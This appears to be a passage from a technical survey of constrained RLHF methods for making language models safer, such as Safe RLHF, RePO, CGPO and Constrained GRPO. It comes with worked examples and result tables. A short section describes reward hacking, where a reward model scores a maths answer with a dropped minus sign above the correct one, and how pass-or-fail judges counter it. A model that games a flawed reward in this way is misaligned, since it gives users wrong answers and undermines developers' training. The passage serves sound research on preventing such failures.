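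Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues, on Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. They measured safety on a held-out test set with the cost model used in training. They also had GPT-4o judge safety, mostly on prompts from other datasets.

| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
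|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO had the highest share of safe responses on both models and according to both judges, and it did not reduce helpfulness. On Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's average cost was nearly as low as RePO's, but more than twice as many of its responses were unsafe (9.4 against 3.9 per cent), as expected under safety compensation.

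Peng and colleagues overstate their case when they present the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification alone. The Alpaca-7B baselines were models that other teams had released, and on Llama3.2-3B the learning rate was two and a half times higher for RePO than for Safe RLHF. The batch experiments with five seeds are better evidence that the average constraint causes the problem. RePO also falls well short of its own requirement. Between 4 and 9 per cent of its test responses failed according to the cost model used to train it, and GPT-4o rated roughly 30 per cent unsafe.

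### What the equivalence theorem needs

Peng and colleagues prove that the per-response problem is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C,0)\big]$$

As with the Lagrangian, the proof lets λ grow without limit, which now rules out any policy with a rectified cost above zero. The theorem is correct, but it depends on λ being unbounded. In the experiments, λ ran from 1 to 15 for Alpaca-7B and from 1 to 80 for Llama3.2-3B.

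An average constraint normally has a finite multiplier that solves the constrained problem exactly, provided that some policy beats the threshold by a margin. A rectified cost cannot be negative, so no policy can beat a threshold of zero by a margin. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their λ as a penalty that never decreases rather than a Lagrange multiplier. With a KL penalty, any finite λ leaves some probability on every failing response the reference policy could give.

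How much probability a violating response keeps depends on how far it falls below the floor. In the three-response example with a floor of 0.5, response A falls short by 0.5. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy gives A 88 per cent of the time at λ = 1, 4.5 per cent at λ = 2 and 0.03 per cent at λ = 3. A response that misses the floor by only 0.01 is much harder to remove. Even λ = 15 makes it only about 4.5 times less likely than without the penalty. A capped multiplier therefore nearly eliminates serious violations but leaves slight ones, which may be acceptable when the score is noisy near the floor.

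The algorithm also differs from the theorem in how it weights cost. RePO divides by 1 + λ, so an unsafe response's reward has a weight of 1/(1+λ) and its cost a weight of λ/(1+λ), apart from fixed scaling factors. At λ = 15 these weights are 1/16 and 15/16. Raising λ further reduces the weight on reward slightly, but the weight on cost can never exceed 1. RePO would therefore not approach the theorem's infinite penalty even without a cap. It still implements a sensible rule, which gives a response full credit for helpfulness only if it is safe.

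None of this is likely to explain the 4 to 9 per cent of unsafe responses, because at the theoretical optimum even λ = 15 would make a response with a cost of 5 extremely rare. Imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar test prompts are more plausible causes, and a larger multiplier would not necessarily fix either.

### The objection that per-response constraints are brittle

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, deliberately keep the constraint on the average. They argue that enforcing safety on every sample would require a worst-case constraint over the whole space of responses, "leading to brittle max-violation optimization". Their method, CS-RLHF, also uses a rectified penalty, but it averages the costs before rectifying, whereas RePO rectifies each cost first. In the two-prompt example, where the average cost is −2.5, the penalty is 2.5 under RePO but zero under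 CS-RLHF, so CS-RLHF still allows safety compensation.

The objection applies to a method that searches for the single worst response and trains against it, since one strange output could then dominate an update. RePO instead averages the violations in a batch, so a rare failure has little influence. Pandit and colleagues are also not entirely consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, they criticise Lagrangian methods for working only on average and call per-instance guarantees essential against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

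Their own evidence on cost models gives a better argument for brittleness. They found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words even in harmless replies. For example, it classed a refusal to help someone get into government databases as unsafe, apparently because the refusal mentioned social engineering and called it dangerous. A mistake like this moves the average slightly closer to the limit under an average constraint, but a per-response constraint forbids the good answer outright. If the cost model rejects every reasonable answer to a prompt, the per-response requirement can be met only by giving a bad one. A stricter requirement therefore depends more on the accuracy of individual scores.

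Hounie and colleagues address this problem without returning to the average. Requirements on every example can be too strict when some examples are outliers or conflict with the main task. Their method therefore lets each example miss its threshold by some amount *u* and penalises the square of *u*, so that one large miss is penalised more than several small ones with the same total. Allowing a set share of failures would also help, but it would treat a trivial failure and a catastrophic one alike. The developer must again choose a weight, which sets how heavily misses are penalised, but it now applies only to examples that miss their thresholds. As the weight grows, the requirements approach their original strictness.

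### Constraining the whole distribution of costs

Another option is to compare the full range of a policy's costs with that of a reference policy. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which compares quantiles. *Q*(0.95), for example, is the cost that 95 per cent of responses do not exceed. If the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile, the new policy is no more likely to exceed any given level of harm. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

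The constraint that RAD trains with is weaker than that:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, so the integral adds up the improvements over the reference policy and ignores any deterioration. The weight *w* sets how much each quantile matters. Suppose every response from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while the new policy scores −20 on 95 per cent of responses and +50 on the rest. With equal weights, the integral is 19, above the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues use. The worst responses have nevertheless become far worse, which is safety compensation again, so the guarantee holds in full only if no quantile gets worse. They say this is typically close to true by the end of training. Even then, with equal weights, it guarantees only a reduction in the average cost.

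The weights are the more useful part of the method. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles constrains the average cost of the worst responses, a measure known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In the example above, CVaR over the worst 5 per cent would not improve, and the policy would fail.

The experiments fit this reading. Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and had the cost model judge the responses. With CVaR weights, 97 per cent were safe, compared with 93 per cent for Safe RLHF and 55 per cent for the starting model. With equal weights the figure was 92 per cent, and with all the weight around a single quantile it was 88 per cent, varying widely between runs. Both of these are below Safe RLHF, although the paper says that RAD models consistently beat it on this measure. The CVaR model produced more safe responses than the Safe RLHF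 model but had a higher average cost, so the pass rate can improve while the average gets worse.

The gain was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR model's response more harmless in 28.6 per cent of comparisons and the Safe RLHF model's in 24.9 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The CVaR model also tended to score lower on helpfulness than the Safe RLHF model.

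### Two versions of CGPO's condition

CGPO belongs at the strict end. Xu and colleagues write Σ for the set of prompt-response pairs that satisfy every constraint, and require

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\big((x,y)\in\Sigma\big) \ge 1$$

together with a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this means that every response must pass every judge. It matches their description of the aim, such as strictly requiring correct answers to mathematics problems.

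The two conditions can conflict. If the reference policy passes on a prompt with probability *p*, any policy that always passes on that prompt has a KL divergence of at least log(1/*p*) on it. This minimum is 2.3 for a problem that the reference policy solves one time in ten, and 13.8 for one that it solves one time in a million. If the average of these minimums over the dataset exceeds the KL limit, no policy satisfies both conditions.

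A later paper from Meta gives a different formula. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, train models to check and correct their own mathematics, and they implement part of the training within CGPO. The two papers share several authors, including Tengyu Xu. In their summary of CGPO, the condition is

$$P_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\,y\sim\pi}\big((x,y)\in\Sigma\big) > 0$$

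Taken literally, the later formula requires only that the policy can pass sometimes, so a policy that fails 999,999 times in a million satisfies it. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the change, and it may be a slip, but it does describe what their training procedure needs. The procedure samples several responses to each question, picks the best, and drops the question if none is good enough. If a policy solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, it has a 57 per cent chance of producing at least one correct solution in eight attempts, and training can then reinforce that solution. If the policy never solves the problem, there is no correct solution to reinforce. The original formula therefore describes what CGPO aims for, while the later one describes the minimum a policy must be able to do for training to begin.

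### What "hard" can mean

Researchers often call a per-response constraint "hard" and an average constraint "soft". *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, for instance, calls its limit on expected cost a soft constraint. The closed-form solution for an average constraint assigns some probability to every response that the reference policy can give, however harmful.

Whatever constraint its developers used in training, a language model computes the probability of each token with a softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Every possible response therefore has some chance of appearing, including every response that fails, so a model that samples from its full distribution cannot satisfy the requirement for every response. In the papers on training, "hard" describes an objective in which neither a high reward nor extra safety on other responses can make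 up for a failure. *SB-TRPO* defends such an objective by arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and that a threshold above zero would permit some.

Developers can measure only the finished model's failure rate, so in practice they are checking the third requirement with a small α. Sampling can show that the rate is probably below some level, but never that it is zero. Whether the rate is low enough depends on how the model is used. At one failure in 10,000, a model that gives a million responses a day will fail about 100 times a day.

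To rule out failures, a developer has to act on the output, for example by running a judge on each finished response and withholding those that fail. This enforces the constraint on every response that reaches a user, but only as measured by the judge.

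## Enforcing a threshold with an adjustable penalty

A developer rarely knows the right multiplier λ before training. Huang and colleagues estimate it from sampled responses, but most other methods start with a rough value and adjust it during training, raising λ while the policy violates the constraint and lowering it while the policy satisfies it. These are called primal-dual methods, and Safe RLHF is the best-known one for language models.

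### The loop

Suppose a cost *c* must average at most τ. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward and cost models score every response.
3. The algorithm compares the batch's average cost, *ĉ*, with τ and changes λ.
4. An optimiser such as PPO updates the policy with *r* − λ*c* as the score, along with the usual KL penalty.

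The last two steps can come in either order. The change to λ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{c} - \tau)\big)$$

where η sets the size of the step. The maximum stops λ from going negative, which would reward harm. For a safety score *g* = −*c* with threshold *b*, the term in brackets becomes *b* − *ĝ*. This is a step down the slope of the function *D*(λ) from the earlier derivation, except that the average comes from the current policy, which may not yet be the best one for the current λ.

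That difference causes overshoot. In the three-response example with a threshold of 0.6 and β = 0.1, the correct multiplier is 1.04. Suppose λ starts at 0.9, the policy is already the best one for that weight, and η is 1. Suppose also that each policy update moves the log-probabilities half of the way towards the best policy for the current λ. The first eight rounds are:

| Round | Average safety | Average reward | New λ |
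|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 1.05 |

The policy meets the threshold in round 2, but λ is then well above 1.04 and the policy is still adjusting to it. Safety therefore keeps rising, to 0.73, which reduces reward. By the time λ has come down, the policy is heading below the threshold. The swings shrink, but a developer who stops after round 6 gets a model that does not meet the threshold.

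A smaller step avoids the overshoot but takes longer. With η = 0.05, average safety rises steadily but reaches only 0.57 after 20 rounds. Real training also has to estimate the average from samples. With a batch of 64 responses, the estimate in this example would typically be off by about 0.06, so at η = 1 the noise alone would move λ enough to change average safety by about 0.1.

### Safe RLHF

In October 2023, Dai and colleagues applied this loop to helpfulness and harm, after collecting separate data on each. Crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including hate speech and financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference.

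The cost model learns from both the rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which *y*₁ is the more harmful response, its training loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big)$$

where *s* is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two compare each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the boundary of safety and has a cost of zero. A harmful response should score above it and a harmless one below. These two terms give the cost its meaningful zero.

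During training, Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

Here *J*_C is a moving average of the cost minus its limit, and α is a learning rate. Updating the logarithm keeps λ above zero but makes a small λ slow to grow. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, one update raises a λ of 1 by about 8 per cent and a λ of 0.1 by less than 1 per cent. So if λ has shrunk while the model was safe, it will rise slowly when harmful responses return.

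Dai and colleagues also divide the policy update by 1 + λ, which stops a large multiplier from producing huge updates. They split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost, so the policy maximises *r* − λ*c* with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2. A higher λ therefore also holds the policy closer to the reference, and a given λ has a weaker effect than it would in the standard objective.

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the policy. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that made the latest model give harmful answers, and added them to the data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08 per cent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model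 led Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.

This is a large improvement on both criteria. But Alpaca-7B was easy to improve, and the new data and the attacks must have contributed, so the results don't isolate the effect of the multiplier.

Dai and colleagues came closer to doing so in a separate experiment. They trained models with *r* − ν*c* as the score, fixing ν at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 compared the models' responses with Alpaca-7B's. The extreme weights improved one criterion at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two criteria together. In theory, some fixed weight should match the final λ. It may lie between the values they tried, or the changing λ may have helped the optimiser reach a better policy than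 a constant weight would. The experiment shows that an adaptive weight can beat a coarse search, which is useful in practice, but it doesn't rule out a fixed weight that would do as well.

Dai and colleagues still had to choose settings for the adaptive method. Between the first and second rounds, they lowered the cost limit from 0 to −3, halved the starting λ and quadrupled its learning rate. In the third round, they doubled the starting λ, returning it to its first-round value.

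### Stopping at the point where a score stops being useful

In Safe RLHF, the cost model's zero is a natural threshold. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) instead use constraints to prevent overoptimization, and they choose their thresholds by experiment. They set each threshold at what they call the proxy point, the score beyond which further training against a reward model makes responses worse.

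Moskovitz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the line's wording matched what the person in the transcript had said. The other measured whether the line had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. To measure quality, they averaged three other measures of word overlap and three of diversity. No people judged the responses. The researchers say they chose the measures so that over-optimisation would occur.

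To find the proxy points, they trained models on each reward alone without a KL penalty, and in both cases quality rose and then fell. The two rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other, and the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. They fitted a surface to all the measurements and took the proxy points from its highest point, at a METEOR score of 0.23 and an intent score of 0.48.

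The constrained training then reverses the usual roles by making closeness to the original model the primary objective and the reward scores the constraints. One version requires each score to reach at least its proxy point. Another requires each score to equal its proxy point, so its multiplier can become negative and push an excessive score back down. Both versions ended with higher quality than PPO on a weighted sum, and the equality version did slightly better. The equality version's advantage depended on the thresholds, since setting them 10 per cent too low or too high reduced quality.

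This comparison is fairer to fixed weights than Dai and colleagues' is, because Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO ten runs to find its best weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When they trained both methods for three times the planned length, the constrained method was more stable. A weight that works for one training length may stop working in a longer run, but the constraint still applies. However, these results come from one small model on one task, with a quality measure chosen to show the problem.

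Ten preliminary runs would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also searched for the thresholds within a single run of twice the normal length, using Nelder-Mead, a method that repeatedly moves the worst of a few candidate points towards better ones. It reached strong results with a fraction of the total compute, although it sometimes settled on a local peak. The method still has to measure true quality repeatedly during training, which could take a lot of people's time if it requires human ratings.

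*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the method as a baseline, with a language model as the reward model. It finds the proxy point several times and keeps the most conservative value. This lowers the risk of over-optimisation, but Moskovitz and colleagues' test suggests that setting the threshold too low also reduces quality somewhat.

### Several multipliers under GRPO

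GRPO adds a complication, because it standardises scores within each group of responses. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, analyses what this does to learned multipliers. If the algorithm first combines the scores into *S* = λ_R*R* − λ₁*C*₁ − λ₂*C*₂ and then standardises *S*, each criterion enters the update with an effective weight of

$$\tilde\lambda_j = \lambda_j\,\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_S}$$

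where σⱼ is the standard deviation of criterion *j* within the group and σ_S that of the combined score. A criterion on which the responses differ little therefore has little influence. And because σ_S depends on every multiplier, raising one of them weakens all the other criteria.

For example, suppose the reward and the first cost each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the second cost has a standard deviation of 0.1, and all three vary independently. If every multiplier is 1, the effective weights are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.14. Tripling the first constraint's multiplier changes them to 0.32, 0.95 and 0.06. The first constraint's weight rises by only about a third, while the other two weights fall by more than half.

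Within a group, the shared denominator scales both the reward and the second cost, so their ratio stays the same. But σ_S differs from prompt to prompt, so the multipliers also change how much each prompt counts, and they change the strength of the scores relative to the KL penalty.

Constrained GRPO, the proposed method, standardises the reward and each cost separately before combining them with the multipliers. The weights 1, 3 and 1 then apply to the standardised scores in those proportions. Raising one multiplier still slightly reduces the influence of the others, because the method makes the multipliers and the reward's weight sum to one. GDPO uses the same order of operations, but with fixed weights. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the result no longer corresponds exactly to the original Lagrangian. For example, if only one response in 16 fails, its standardised cost is nearly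 4, so a rare failure gets a large penalty.

They first tested this in the lava environment, where the agent also had to keep a battery charged. Each constraint allowed violations in at most 1 per cent of outcomes. Combining first drove both violation rates almost to zero early in training and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. Standardising first let the rates rise to about 1 per cent, which gave the agent more freedom to reach its goal, as the thresholds were meant to do. Its results also varied less across five random seeds.

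The second test used a three-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans a car's path. The primary objective was progress and comfort. The constraints required at least 99 per cent of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area, and follow the correct direction. An overall score from 0 to 1 combines all of these, and is 0 for any scene in which the plan breaks one of the rules.

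| Method | In drivable area (real scenes) | No at-fault collision (real scenes) | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Hand-chosen weights, standardised first | 76.5% | 93.2% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| PPO with learned multipliers | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
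| Constrained GRPO, standardised first | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Learned multipliers clearly beat the hand-chosen weights, which Girgis and colleagues had based on the starting model's weaknesses. Standardising first also helped on both kinds of scene. But no method reached 99 per cent on the drivable area, and PPO with learned multipliers did better on the synthetic scenes. Another baseline used the overall score as GRPO's reward, so a plan that broke a rule earned nothing. It scored 0.612 on real scenes, below the starting model. GRPO has nothing to learn from when every response in a group gets zero, whereas with separate penalties, a plan that breaks one rule can still get a different reward from a plan that breaks three.

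The last test used grade-school mathematics problems. Here short answers were the primary objective, while correctness, the required format and giving the answer as an integer were constraints. This prevents the policy from shortening its answers by getting them wrong, the problem that GDPO's experiments with length had exposed. The shares of correct answers on the test set were:

| Model size | Threshold | PPO with learned multipliers | GDPO | Constrained GRPO, combined first | Constrained GRPO, standardised first |
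|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion | 90% | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 95% | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

Standardising first gave much better accuracy than combining first at every model size, and at the largest size it made answers about twice as long (257 tokens on average, against 120). This is the intended effect of the constraint, which prioritises correctness over brevity when correctness is below its threshold. PPO was marginally more accurate at seven billion parameters but used 328 tokens.

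### Thresholds on preferences

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) applies multipliers without a reward model or fresh samples. Its method, MOPO, uses a fixed dataset in which people compared pairs of responses on several criteria. MOPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a comparison policy on the main criterion. For each secondary criterion, the corresponding probability must stay above a threshold. This threshold is easy to interpret, since 0.6 on harmlessness means the policy must win at least 60 per cent of comparisons on that criterion.

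MOPO alternates between raising the multiplier of any secondary criterion that falls short of its threshold and fine-tuning the policy on the dataset's responses, giving more weight to those that do well under the current multipliers. A finite dataset gives only a rough estimate of each probability, so MOPO requires a pessimistic estimate to reach the threshold. It computes this estimate by shifting the weight of the data towards unfavourable comparisons, within a limit on KL divergence.

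Agnihotri and colleagues say that suitable thresholds are unknown in practice, so at regular intervals the practical version of MOPO resets each threshold to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved, instead of keeping it at a stated target. It replaces the reference policy at the same time. The developer therefore chooses how far performance on a criterion may fall between resets, and these losses can add up. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy falls to its threshold every time, it could lose about 65 per cent of its original level over ten resets.

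*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* fine-tuned phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and scored its responses with public reward models for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. MOPO's normalised scores were 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17. The strongest baseline, Rewards-in-Context, which includes the desired scores in the prompt, got 0.18, 0.07 and 0.20. A model trained for helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on that criterion but was negative on the other two. MOPO was therefore a good compromise, though slightly worse than Rewards-in-Context on harmlessness. The abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version reports that MOPO beat the baselines across the objectives on models with several billion parameters.

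### A fixed penalty that switches off

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, drops the learned multiplier. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-\tau,\; 0\big)$$

with a fixed λ and the usual KL penalty. Unlike a weighted sum, this penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit.

As a result, λ has to be large enough but doesn't have to be exactly right. Optimisation theorists call this an exact penalty. In the three-response example, any λ of 1.04 or more gives the constrained optimum, with average safety of 0.6. In a plain weighted sum, any λ above 1.04 would overshoot the threshold, so the penalty is easier to set than a weight.

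Pandit and colleagues prove a more cautious result, which requires a larger λ when the permitted violation is smaller. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and the average cost may exceed its limit by at most 0.01, λ must be at least 1,000, so that the penalty for any larger violation outweighs any possible gain in reward. In their experiments, they choose a moderate λ by trying several values, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply there.

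A fixed penalty also makes training jerky, because it applies in full when the estimated cost is just above the limit and not at all when it is just below. With λ = 2 in the three-response example, a policy that stays near the threshold would have to receive the penalty on about half its updates to balance the reward. A larger λ makes the corrections rarer but larger, and noise in the estimate can trigger them at the wrong time. Once a learned multiplier has settled, it applies a steady penalty instead of switching on and off.

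On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF in 54 per cent of comparisons for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness, with ties counting as half. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labelled examples. They argue that the old cost model was poor, so the new one may well explain most of the improvement. A test of the fixed penalty would need the same cost model for both methods.

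### Is the stated target worth the tuning?

With a learned multiplier, the developer no longer has to search for a weight, but has to find a suitable threshold, starting λ and learning rate instead. Moskovitz and colleagues also had to limit their multipliers to a fixed range, reduce the optimiser's momentum so that λ didn't stay high after the policy complied, and avoid relying on the value network's inaccurate early estimates. Their version that maximised both rewards while keeping each below its proxy point did worse than the other constrained versions, which they attribute to instability.

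The settings for λ are usually easier to correct than a weight. When λ oscillates or rises too slowly, a plot of the average cost against its limit shows the problem during the run. With a weighted sum, the training curve is equally smooth whatever the trade-off, so the developer discovers a bad weight by evaluating the finished model. The same λ settings may also suit several thresholds, while a weighted sum needs a new search for the right weight at each one.

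Swings matter most at the end of training. Standard theory for these methods covers the average of the policies over all rounds, but developers deploy a single model. Li and colleagues modify the updates so that the last policy converges under their assumptions. A simpler precaution is to save several versions and keep the most helpful one that meets the threshold on held-out prompts.

Even a stable run guarantees the target only on the data used to adjust λ. In the mathematics experiment, every constrained model met its correctness threshold on the training problems, but on the test problems Constrained GRPO with separate standardisation fell short by 4, 10 and 6 percentage points at the three model sizes. A developer who needs 90 per cent correctness in use would have to adjust λ on held-out problems or set a stricter threshold in training, and finding how much stricter would again take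 some trial and error.

An impossible threshold causes worse trouble because the multiplier never stops rising. When the multipliers must sum to one, as in Constrained GRPO, the impossible constraint takes weight from the reward and from constraints that the policy could have met. Girgis and colleagues warn that progress on those can stop entirely, which is partly why they chose a different correctness threshold for each model size. The developer therefore needs a fair idea of what the model can achieve before setting a threshold, and for a new task, finding out may take a training run.

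## Enforcing criteria with pass-or-fail judges

CGPO has no multiplier to tune. During training, judges check every response the policy generates, and a response that fails any check earns no reward. Xu and colleagues call this a primal method and argue that it is easier to use than a primal-dual method, which needs extensive tuning, especially when the constraints are of several kinds.

### One round of CGPO

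For a single task, each round of training has four steps (the full method runs several tasks side by side):

1. The current policy generates *K* responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. Every judge for the task checks every response.
3. The algorithm puts the responses that pass all the judges in one group and the rest in another.
4. An optimiser updates the policy, either making good passing responses more likely and failing ones less likely, or training on the passing responses alone.

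The printed algorithm contradicts the text on the third step. In the text, a response violates the constraints if it fails any one judge. But the pseudocode joins the verdicts with the symbol for "or":

$$v = J_1(x,y) \lor J_2(x,y) \lor \dots \lor J_M(x,y)$$

Responses with *v* = 1 go into the passing group. The printed formula combines the judges' results with "or", so if *J* = 1 means a pass, a response would need to satisfy only one judge. For example, CGPO checks answers to trivia questions for false refusals and for factual errors. A confident wrong answer is not a refusal, so it would pass under this formula. The "or" is almost certainly a misprint, since the formula needs "and" (∧) to match the text. Implementing the pseudocode literally would give a much weaker constraint.

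For each language-model judge, CGPO compares the probabilities that the judge gives to two words, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and takes the more likely word as the verdict instead of having the judge write one out. This removes the randomness of sampling but also discards the judge's confidence, so a response passes whether the judge gives "safe" a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent.

### The three optimisers

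Xu and colleagues offer three optimisers for the fourth step. Calibrated-Regularized Policy Gradient (CRPG) begins by making scores comparable across prompts. Each prompt has a baseline response *ȳ*, and the calibrated reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the baseline:

$$R_{\mathrm{cal}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$$

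This always lies between 0 and 1, so one response with an extreme raw score can't dominate an update. CRPG then sets the reward to zero if the response fails, and shrinks it as the policy drifts from the reference:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_{\mathrm{cal}}(x,y)\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \dfrac{\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}}\right) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every judge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

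If KL_max is 10 and a response is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely as under the reference policy, it keeps 80 per cent of its reward. Finally, CRPG subtracts the batch's average reward from each response's reward. The policy gradient raises the log-probability of responses with a positive result and lowers that of responses with a negative one.

Constrained Online Direct Preference Optimization (CODPO) applies the DPO loss to responses that the policy has just generated. For each prompt it takes the passing response with the highest reward, *y*⁺, and the failing response with the lowest, *y*⁻:

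$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

This rule for choosing *y*⁻ seems a poor fit for a method meant to stop reward hacking. Training with a reward model reinforces failing responses that score high, but CODPO picks the failing response with the lowest score.

Calibrated-Regularized Reward Ranking Finetuning (CRRAFT) adapts RAFT. It discards every response that fails a judge or has drifted beyond KL_max, keeps the remaining response with the highest reward, *y*\*, and fine-tunes the policy on it. The calibrated reward serves as a weight, so the update maximises

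$$R_{\mathrm{cal}}(x,y^*)\,\log\pi(y^*|x)$$

and prompts on which the policy clearly beat the baseline count for more. CRRAFT never trains directly against a failing response.

### A wrong answer with a higher score

One of Xu and colleagues' examples of reward hacking shows what the judge changes. The task is to simplify 9 × 12/7 × (−35/36), which equals −15. The reward model gives 4.75 to a response that drops the minus sign and answers 15, but only 4.59 to a correct response.

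Suppose the correct response is also the baseline, these two responses make up the whole batch, and the policy has not yet moved from the reference. Under CRPG, the calculation is:

| | Wrong answer (15) | Right answer (−15) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4.75 | 4.59 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Push without the judge | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Reward after the judge | 0 | 0.50 |
| Push with the judge | −0.25 | +0.25 |

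Without the judge, training would slowly teach the model to drop minus signs. Adding the judge makes training favour keeping them instead, with an effect about twelve times as strong.

CODPO would pair the right answer with the wrong one, and the size of the update would not depend on the scores. CRRAFT would fine-tune on the right answer with a weight of 0.50, and the wrong answer would become less likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

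### Does this solve the constrained problem?

CGPO's stated goal is to maximise reward while ensuring that every response passes every judge. A gated reward achieves this if the policy can be any distribution and can drift without limit. Calibrated rewards are always above zero, so moving probability from a failing response to a passing one raises the expected reward. The best policy therefore always passes, provided every prompt has at least one passing response.

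This argument assumes that passing responses get higher rewards than failing ones, which an uncalibrated reward doesn't guarantee. In the three-response example, the full answer, the careful answer and the refusal have rewards of 1, 0.3 and 0, and safety scores of 0, 0.6 and 1. A gate at 0.5 leaves rewards of 0, 0.3 and 0, so the careful answer has the highest reward, as intended. With a gate at 0.7, only the refusal passes, but its reward is already zero, so training doesn't favour it over a dangerous answer. Calibrating against the full answer would give the refusal a reward of σ(−1), or 0.27, which is higher than the zero given to failing answers.

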